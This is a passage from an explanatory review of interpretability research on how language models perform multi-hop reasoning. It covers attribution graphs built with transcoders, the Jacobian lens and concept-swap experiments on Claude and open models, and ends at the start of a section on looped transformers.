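The best evidence for this diagnosis comes from a fix based on it. The researchers trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, giving them the entity and the relation as internal vectors instead of words. The training included no two-hop questions about those facts, yet the model became much better at using them as a second hop. Sharing weights between the lower and upper halves also helped, as Wang and colleagues had found. In one comparison, a GPT-style model with shared weights scored 97% when only the second fact was held out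 and 84% when both were. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the scores were 79% and 66%.

In this failure, the model identifies the bridge entity early enough, but its upper layers can't use it, so the problem differs slightly from hopping too late. The two accounts still overlap, because Biran and colleagues also suspected that upper layers lack some of the necessary facts. In the small model without shared weights, the layer-1 and layer-5 vectors for the same bridge entity were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (1 means the same direction). With shared weights, the similarity was 0.81. If large models also store entities differently in different layers, it isn't obvious why back-patching works, since it relies on lower layers using a vector from a higher layer.

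The mismatch may also explain why Balesni and colleagues saw no benefit from training second facts into the upper layers. They presented those facts as ordinary text, so the upper layers learned to respond to an entity the model had just read by name. This may not prepare those layers to respond to an entity the model had worked out internally.

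## The capital of the state containing Dallas: attribution graphs

Biran and colleagues knew the bridge entity of every question in advance and looked for it in the activations. Researchers who build an attribution graph instead start from the answer, trace what contributed to it, and only then try to work out what the contributors represent. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin", and an internal representation of Texas contributed to this answer.

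SOCRATES would exclude this question because many web pages mention both Dallas and Austin, so a correct answer alone is not evidence that a model first identified Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku simultaneously uses a route through Texas and a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

### Imitating the MLPs

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The paper therefore traces the units of a transcoder instead of neurons. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's neurons, but only a few are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate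 it most. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already traced circuits through such features.

An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

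Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction of the true MLP output y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The first sum penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises active features, and because tanh levels off at 1, it works roughly like a count of them. The setting λ determines how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list (c is another setting).

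The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model smaller than Haiku, using text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases.

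### Building the graph

A replacement model that agrees half the time is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors of its rescaling steps, and hold both fixed.
2. At every layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. These constants are called error nodes. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
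3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one.
4. They prune the graph.
5. They group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes", such as one for Texas.

Step 3 is simple because step 1 froze the attention patterns and scaling factors, which leaves only linear operations between one feature and the next. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a single number:

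A(s→t) = a_s · Σ W_dec,s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) W_enc,t

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads. W_dec,s(ℓ) is the vector s writes to layer ℓ, J carries it to t's layer and position through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and W_enc,t is the direction t responds to. The influences on a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so the trace stops when it reaches one.

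Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If A now stands for the table of these shares, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths, since A covers direct links, A² two-step paths, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

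### A toy graph with two routes

Here is an invented graph for the Dallas prompt, simplified by leaving out the word "capital":

| Influence from | on Texas | on the logit for Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 3 | 2 |
| Texas | – | 6 |
| Error nodes | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

Dallas supplies 3/4 of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 6/10 of the input to Austin, so the two-step route has a strength of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The direct route adds 2/10 = 0.2, which brings Dallas's total influence on the answer to 0.65. The other 0.35 comes from error nodes, with 0.2 reaching Austin directly and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 passing through Texas.

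Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes, here 0.65. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the explained share of each node's inputs, weighting each node by its influence on the output. Austin has an explained share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and Texas has an explained share of 0.75 and a weight of 0.6, so the score is (0.8 + 0.45) / 1.6 = 0.78.

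The graph also predicts that setting Texas to zero would lower Austin's logit from 10 to 4. If the runner-up's logit is 5, the model changes its answer, but if it is 3, the model still answers Austin even though Austin's logit has fallen by more than half. An answer can therefore stay the same after an ablation even if the model has no second copy of the ablated information.

Taking absolute values has a drawback: a feature that lowers Austin's probability counts as much as one that raises it. Haiku has a feature that is active when Austin is the likely next word and makes it less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence.

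### What Haiku did with Dallas

In the real graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of the answer, and they also raise that probability directly. The graph also has direct positive links from Dallas to Austin.

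The attribution graph describes the corrected replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

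The experimental procedure nearly guarantees some of these results. It holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, and within that range the direct effect of one feature on another has to agree with the graph. The drop in the Texas features after suppressing the Dallas features may therefore reveal little about how Haiku works. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

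Their best evidence comes from swapping features between prompts. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and got a matching graph, with California in the middle and Sacramento at the end. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce that answer, and a link from Oakland to Sacramento can't easily explain it, because they inserted features for the state and not for the city. This is close to the stricter test suggested earlier for the Lennon question, in which a representation of Beyoncé would come from a prompt that doesn't mention her song.

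The swap has two weaknesses. To change the answer, researchers often have to activate features far more strongly than they occur naturally, and Lindsey and colleagues needed even stronger activation when they replaced Texas with something that wasn't a US state. Ameisen and colleagues also say they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Biran's repairs had a similar problem, though a search is less likely to produce Sacramento by luck, since it was not an obvious candidate here. I would not read the swap as a measure of how often Haiku goes through the state. It shows that Haiku can reach the answer that way when the state's features are strong, but the shortcut could still contribute much of the answer on the unmodified prompt.

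The Dallas example is also a hand-picked success. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

### How closely graphs match models

Ameisen and colleagues measured the method more systematically on the 18-layer model. One example graph, for a sentence ending in "telephone", had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers the scores further. A graph for an acronym had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, so a graph small enough to read leaves out a lot.

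They also tested whether influence in the graph predicts the effects of ablation in the model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and measured the change in downstream features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72.

A harder test compared how the original model and the corrected replacement model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement worsened over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. This seriously limits the method for multi-step reasoning, because the graph is worst at predicting the later steps of a long chain.

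### The same question in open models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the method. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) described the software and used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found Texas features in the graph, multiplied their activations by −4, and raised the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of Austin fell from 44% to 9%, and Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30%.

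Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two did the work during an Anthropic fellowship. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published their results. They too found that Gemma-2 2B activated Texas features before "say Austin" features, alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides a check without transcoders by tracing 50 questions about state capitals through the raw MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One group in its circuits, also labelled "say a capital", consists of four neurons whose automatic descriptions all mention capitals. The researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand, so some human selection remains.

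Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoder features on their measures of interpretability and completeness. But the two kinds of unit may be more similar than this result suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that most of the transcoders it examined contain a distinct cluster of features that each closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write.

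Newer transcoders also score well on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a training library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These models are much smaller than Haiku, so the scores don't show that graphs of large models have become equally complete.

### Why attention went where it did

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the calculation linear, but it leaves out how the model computed those patterns, which is sometimes the part that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but it didn't show how Haiku identified B as the correct option.

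Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025. An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying the vector there with the vector at the current position, using a learned matrix W_QK. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ · (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

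Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the earlier position. Further terms cover constants and reconstruction error. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend to the earlier position.

On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to option B because of a "correct answer" feature there. These heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the feature on B, adding it to A or C, and checking whether the model's choice moved with it.

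The extension also records which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues describe the residual stream at every layer with sparse features and trace only from one layer to the next. As a result, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method explains a head's raw scores but not its final attention weights, which depend on the scores of all the other positions.

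Others have since applied related ideas to open models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals that cause attention heads to attend where they do, and one of its examples is the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, added a tool in 2026 that includes attention in its graphs.

### Unexplained error and human labels

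Error nodes can hide the most important part of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

A larger transcoder leaves less error, but its features tend to become narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group features by hand, which depends on their judgement. Even for addition, where they could check every case, they had mislabelled features. For example, they mistook a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 as final digits for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

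Lindsey and colleagues limited this subjectivity by choosing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* went further with nine blind case studies, in which the researchers had to infer a feature's meaning from its circuit without seeing the texts that activate it. In one, they worked out that a feature responds to a pattern of surname, year and semicolon, as in academic citations.

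Other researchers have automated the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, keeping only the labelled groups lowered the replacement score from 0.72 to 0.57 and completeness from 0.90 to 0.83. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for the labelling, on 100 prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its state or country. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compresses a Dallas circuit of 50 nodes into seven groups. Automation lets researchers study many more prompts, but a consistent label can still be wrong, so automated groups need to be tested with the same interventions as hand-made ones.

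### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output perfectly and still compute it differently. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, illustrates this with the absolute value of a number, which two units can compute exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a model computes the absolute value of its input, and −3 appears very often in the training data. A transcoder could devote a separate feature to −3 and output 3 whenever that feature is active. Its output would be correct, but a graph built from it would show a memorised case even though the model applies a general rule.

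For multi-step reasoning, a more important distortion is that cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a circuit of several hops as a sum of single hops. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this by training them on a small logical model whose true circuit is known. Training encourages the rewriting because it penalizes active features, and an early feature can write to all later layers. If the Dallas feature writes what a Texas feature would have written, the transcoder needs one fewer active feature. An online account of the same work reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different pictures of the same behaviour.

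This bias makes a Texas step harder to find, so it can't explain why one appeared in Haiku's graph. The direct links from Dallas to Austin are less certain, because some may be real shortcuts and others may be two-step computations that the transcoder has merged into one. Comparing the graph with one built from per-layer transcoders or raw neurons would help distinguish the two.

The length of a path in an attribution graph is a poor measure of reasoning depth because it depends on the type of transcoder used. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Some of the extra steps are repetition. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues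 also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction.

Training the replacement to imitate the model's predictions more closely doesn't necessarily help. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with a variant of per-layer transcoders. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

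The choice of sparse features can also change what kind of algorithm researchers see. Haiku's graphs for addition contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, whereas an analysis of other models found numbers arranged along a helix and added by a trigonometric method. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The transcoder features were useful, but many were specific to a narrow range of years, and the resulting explanation differed somewhat from an earlier analysis of the same task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the pressure for sparsity probably causes this narrowness, and suggest combining graphs from many prompts to recover the general algorithm.

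## The legs of the animal that spins webs: the Jacobian lens

Building an attribution graph requires a trained transcoder and a lot of labelling by hand. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a less laborious way to find intermediate results. It needs only one matrix per layer, and its labels are the tokens of the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and used it on three sizes of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The bridge entity is the spider, which appears in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, "8".

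### Averaging over a thousand texts

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, whereas the J-lens first estimates what they would do. A slight increase in one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ passes through the later layers and changes the final vector at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with a column for each number in the layer-ℓ vector and a row for each number in the final one.

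Gurnee and colleagues average this table over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over every starting position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

(For Sonnet 4.5 they stop one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes adds noise.) To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat it like a final vector:

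lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is the model's last rescaling step, W_U is the output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that such a vector tends to make the model produce, next or later in the text.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up what a representation means with how the model uses it in that prompt. On the spider prompt, strengthening the spider representation should raise the score for "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would link the representation to "8". In most other texts, strengthening it doesn't raise the score for "8" but does tend to make the word "spider" more likely. Averaging keeps this general tendency and cancels most of the prompt-specific effects.

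### Comparing three lenses

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. The tuned lens also applies a correction at each layer, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it often skips to the answer, as expected from its training. In one of their examples, the intermediate step is Mars and the answer is "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it produces meaningless fragments below layer 58 (they number layers as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

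A researcher using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model found the answer before the planet. This would look like the layer-order inversion reported for longer multi-hop questions, but it would be an artifact of the tuned lens.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate results. The J-lens recovered these results best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions. They then removed each lens's direction for the intermediate result from the activations. On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the others. Yet the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network, so the directions that best predict an answer are evidently not the ones that affect it most.

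*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. In later layers it showed "legs" and "claws". This is only one prompt, but the J-lens had the same advantage in a much smaller model from another company.

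Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Nanda agrees that the J-lens works better than the logit lens and notes that it needs little compute, since ten texts are enough for good results. He is less sure of the paper's finer claims about how the representations are organised, some of which may not hold in other models.

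### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses a concept that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another inside the activation. At each layer, every token has its own direction, called its J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ). They place the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

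V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the coefficients c that bring the weighted sum of the two vectors closest to h, and σ swaps the two coefficients.

In this invented example, activations have only two numbers. Let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0), the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8), and the activation h be (3.3, 0.4).

1. The activation equals 3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8), so c = (3, 0.5). It contains a lot of "spider" and little "ant".
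2. Exchanging the amounts gives (0.5, 3).
3. The new activation is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 2.4).

The pseudoinverse is needed because the two vectors overlap. Taking the dot product of the activation with the "ant" vector gives 0.6 × 3.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 2.3, which overstates how much "ant" the activation contains, because most of that score comes from the similarity between the two vectors. In a real model, an activation has thousands of numbers, and the swap leaves everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged.

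When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position in the spider prompt, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6". As with the swap from Texas to California, a memorised link can't explain the new answer. The model apparently retrieved the number of legs for whichever animal the activation represented.

### Testing the swap on more questions

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the real bridge entity. A swap counted as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Just damaging the activations would rarely produce these specific answers.

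The swap could also change the answer directly, without a second hop, if the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8" and the vector for "ant" some of the vector for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the two swaps at different depths. If the concept swap worked only through the part of the answer vector it contained, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier at the median. The model therefore uses the bridge entity before it reaches an answer, at least on the two-hop questions where the swap works.

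The swap failed on 30% of prompts in the larger models, and these failures are harder to interpret. The model may have used a shortcut, it may have used the bridge entity in a form that the J-lens vector doesn't match, or the swap may have been too weak. The success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often these models reason in two hops.

### A small part of the activation

The J-lens was built to find representations that affect what a model says, so a different part of the activation might matter more for reasoning. To investigate this, Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They limited the number of vectors because a model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. They chose 25 because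 that was about the median number of vectors that improved the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions did. These vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

They then built representations of bridge entities without using the J-lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, and subtracted the average for all the bridge entities. They split the result into a J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop prompts, they swapped one bridge entity for another using different parts of these representations:

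| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The two J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part only | 61% |
| The remainder only | 28% |
| The remainder only, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Changing the remainder could lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. For the last row, the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their values from the unmodified run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

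This is good evidence that the small J-space part matters far more for the second hop than its size suggests. But holding it fixed also keeps the original entity, such as China, active in every layer. The 6% result therefore shows only that the remainder can rarely override a J-space that still represents China. The remainder could still contribute meaningfully when both parts represent the same entity, as they normally do.

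### Two intermediate results in order

Arithmetic allows a stricter test of order, because each step has a known result. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the intermediate results are 21 and 42. At the last position of the prompt, none of the three numbers is readable in the first third of the network. All three then rise in the rankings together until they separate around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. 42 takes first place about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the last few layers.

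The numbers rise together, so a measure based on when each one first becomes readable could miss their order completely. The earlier studies of multi-hop questions used this kind of measure.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order with a patching experiment that didn't use the J-lens. They averaged activations over many prompts in which the first result was another number, such as 30, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21. They then added this difference at one layer at a time. At the right layer, this should make the model answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. Changing the first result altered the answer only around layer 71. Changing the second worked around layer 79, and changing the final result worked only in the last few layers. The two methods agree closely, although they were compared on only one type of arithmetic problem.

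For the same sum in Sonnet 4.5, they built an attribution graph whose nodes are J-lens vectors. It needs no transcoder, and every node already has a word as its label. Besides 21, 42 and 49, the graph contains a node for "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into one operation. They tested the graph with swaps:

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
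| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 → another number | 42 plus that number | more likely, but 49 stayed on top |
| 4 or 17 → another number | a different first sum | almost no effect |

The first two rows are the most convincing because the same number, 63, leads to different answers depending on which result it replaces. Later layers must therefore be performing different operations on the two results. A vector that only pushed the model towards a particular answer couldn't produce both answers.

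The last row shows where the graph is incomplete. The J-lens finds 21 only after the model has computed it, and the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. Most of the influence on the output also passes through nodes for the unexplained remainder. Gurnee and colleagues say these graphs are much less complete than those made with transcoders or similar dictionaries of features.

### Removing the J-space

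Swaps test one concept at a time. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. They kept the component for any token among the unmodified model's ten most likely outputs, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. They used three strengths of ablation, which differed in how many layers they covered.

Sonnet 4.5 normally got nearly all of the two-hop questions right, but its accuracy fell almost to zero under the strongest ablation. Its next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage stayed at or near normal.

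On GSM8K mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text stores intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This explanation fits the swap experiments, in which changing an unwritten intermediate result changed the answer.

But the ablation doesn't isolate multi-step reasoning. It also reduced the quality of summaries, translations, sonnets and trivia answers to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Trivia questions mostly require recall, and the model still did well on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The impairment may therefore depend as much on whether the model has to produce its own answer as on the number of steps. The drop on two-hop questions shows that the model needs something in the J-space to answer them, and the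 swaps are better evidence that it needs the bridge entity in particular.

### Words on the list that the model doesn't use

A concept can appear in the J-lens without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then swapped the model's representation of that language for that of another. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable in the J-lens during both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it.

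Nanda gives a reason to expect such extra words. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him at once, including basketball and Chicago, before later text determines which ones are needed. A lens applied there may show facts that don't contribute to the answer. Nanda recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses, and expects it to produce many false positives and miss important things.

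A model can also use a result that never appears in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

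Nanda's explanation of why models have shared representations suggests when the J-lens is likely to miss a step. If many parts of a network produce and use a concept, it is efficient for them all to represent it with the same direction. A concept that one part produces and only one other part uses doesn't need a shared direction, so the J-lens may fail to find it. This could happen with the intermediate concepts in a multi-hop route that training has reinforced very often, but nobody has tested it.

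### Names, numbers and early layers

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for a name or word that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". This seriously limits the lens on multi-hop questions, since many bridge entities are people with long names. On 126 multi-hop prompts, it identified single-token bridge entities well but did much worse as the entities got longer.

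Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a particular word, then averaged the model's activations just before that word would come. Correcting this average for how activations vary in general gives a vector for a word of any length. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model normally answers "Russian". Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the vectors for the first fragments of their names did not. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer too early.

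The J-lens is also limited by depth, because its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Barez and colleagues give its useful range as about 38–92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5, because after that it mainly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack the kind of concepts the lens reads or store them in a form it can't read. This matters because Biran and colleagues, using Patchscopes on other models, first found most bridge entities within roughly the first third of the layers. Patchscopes may have computed some of those entities itself, but the J-lens can't settle this, and it may first show a bridge entity at a later layer than the one where the model computed it.

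Even a clear reading from the lens is only a list of words. It may include "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them.

Swaps also work much better for some kinds of concept than for others. Gurnee and colleagues also tested questions that name a country, a month, an animal or a number, asking four things about each, such as France's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the same swap from France to China changed the answers to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should not have changed all three answers.

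Across all four categories, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 attempts for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. In most failures, the model kept its original answer, though the expected answer often moved up the rankings.

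Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. But this can push an activation into an unnatural state. In the example with two numbers, the doubled swap would leave −2 of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant", and the J-space doesn't allow negative amounts. The extra successes are therefore weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure with number words: the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for number tokens. In the arithmetic experiment, swapping 21 and 42, which the model had computed, changed the answer, but swapping 4 and 17, which were in the prompt, had almost no effect. The number words were also in the prompt, so perhaps the model takes such numbers directly from their tokens and needs the J-space mainly for numbers it computes. One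 could test this directly by asking the same questions about a number that the prompt only implies, such as the number of legs on a spider.

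## Transformers that reuse their layers in a loop

An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once in a forward pass. A looped transformer, also called a depth-recurrent transformer, sends the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token. This could remove an obstacle to multi-hop reasoning, because lower layers that store a fact get another turn after the bridge entity has appeared. (Models that feed a vector back as if it were a word also loop, but they add positions to the text instead of repeating layers.)

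If each loop performed one reasoning step, researchers could follow a model's reasoning by reading its state after every loop. Several studies have tested this, and the results vary by model and tool.

### Effective depth

The number of distinct layers in a looped model determines how many weights it stores. Its effective depth counts how many times a layer runs. For a block of L layers that runs T times,

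effective depth = L × T

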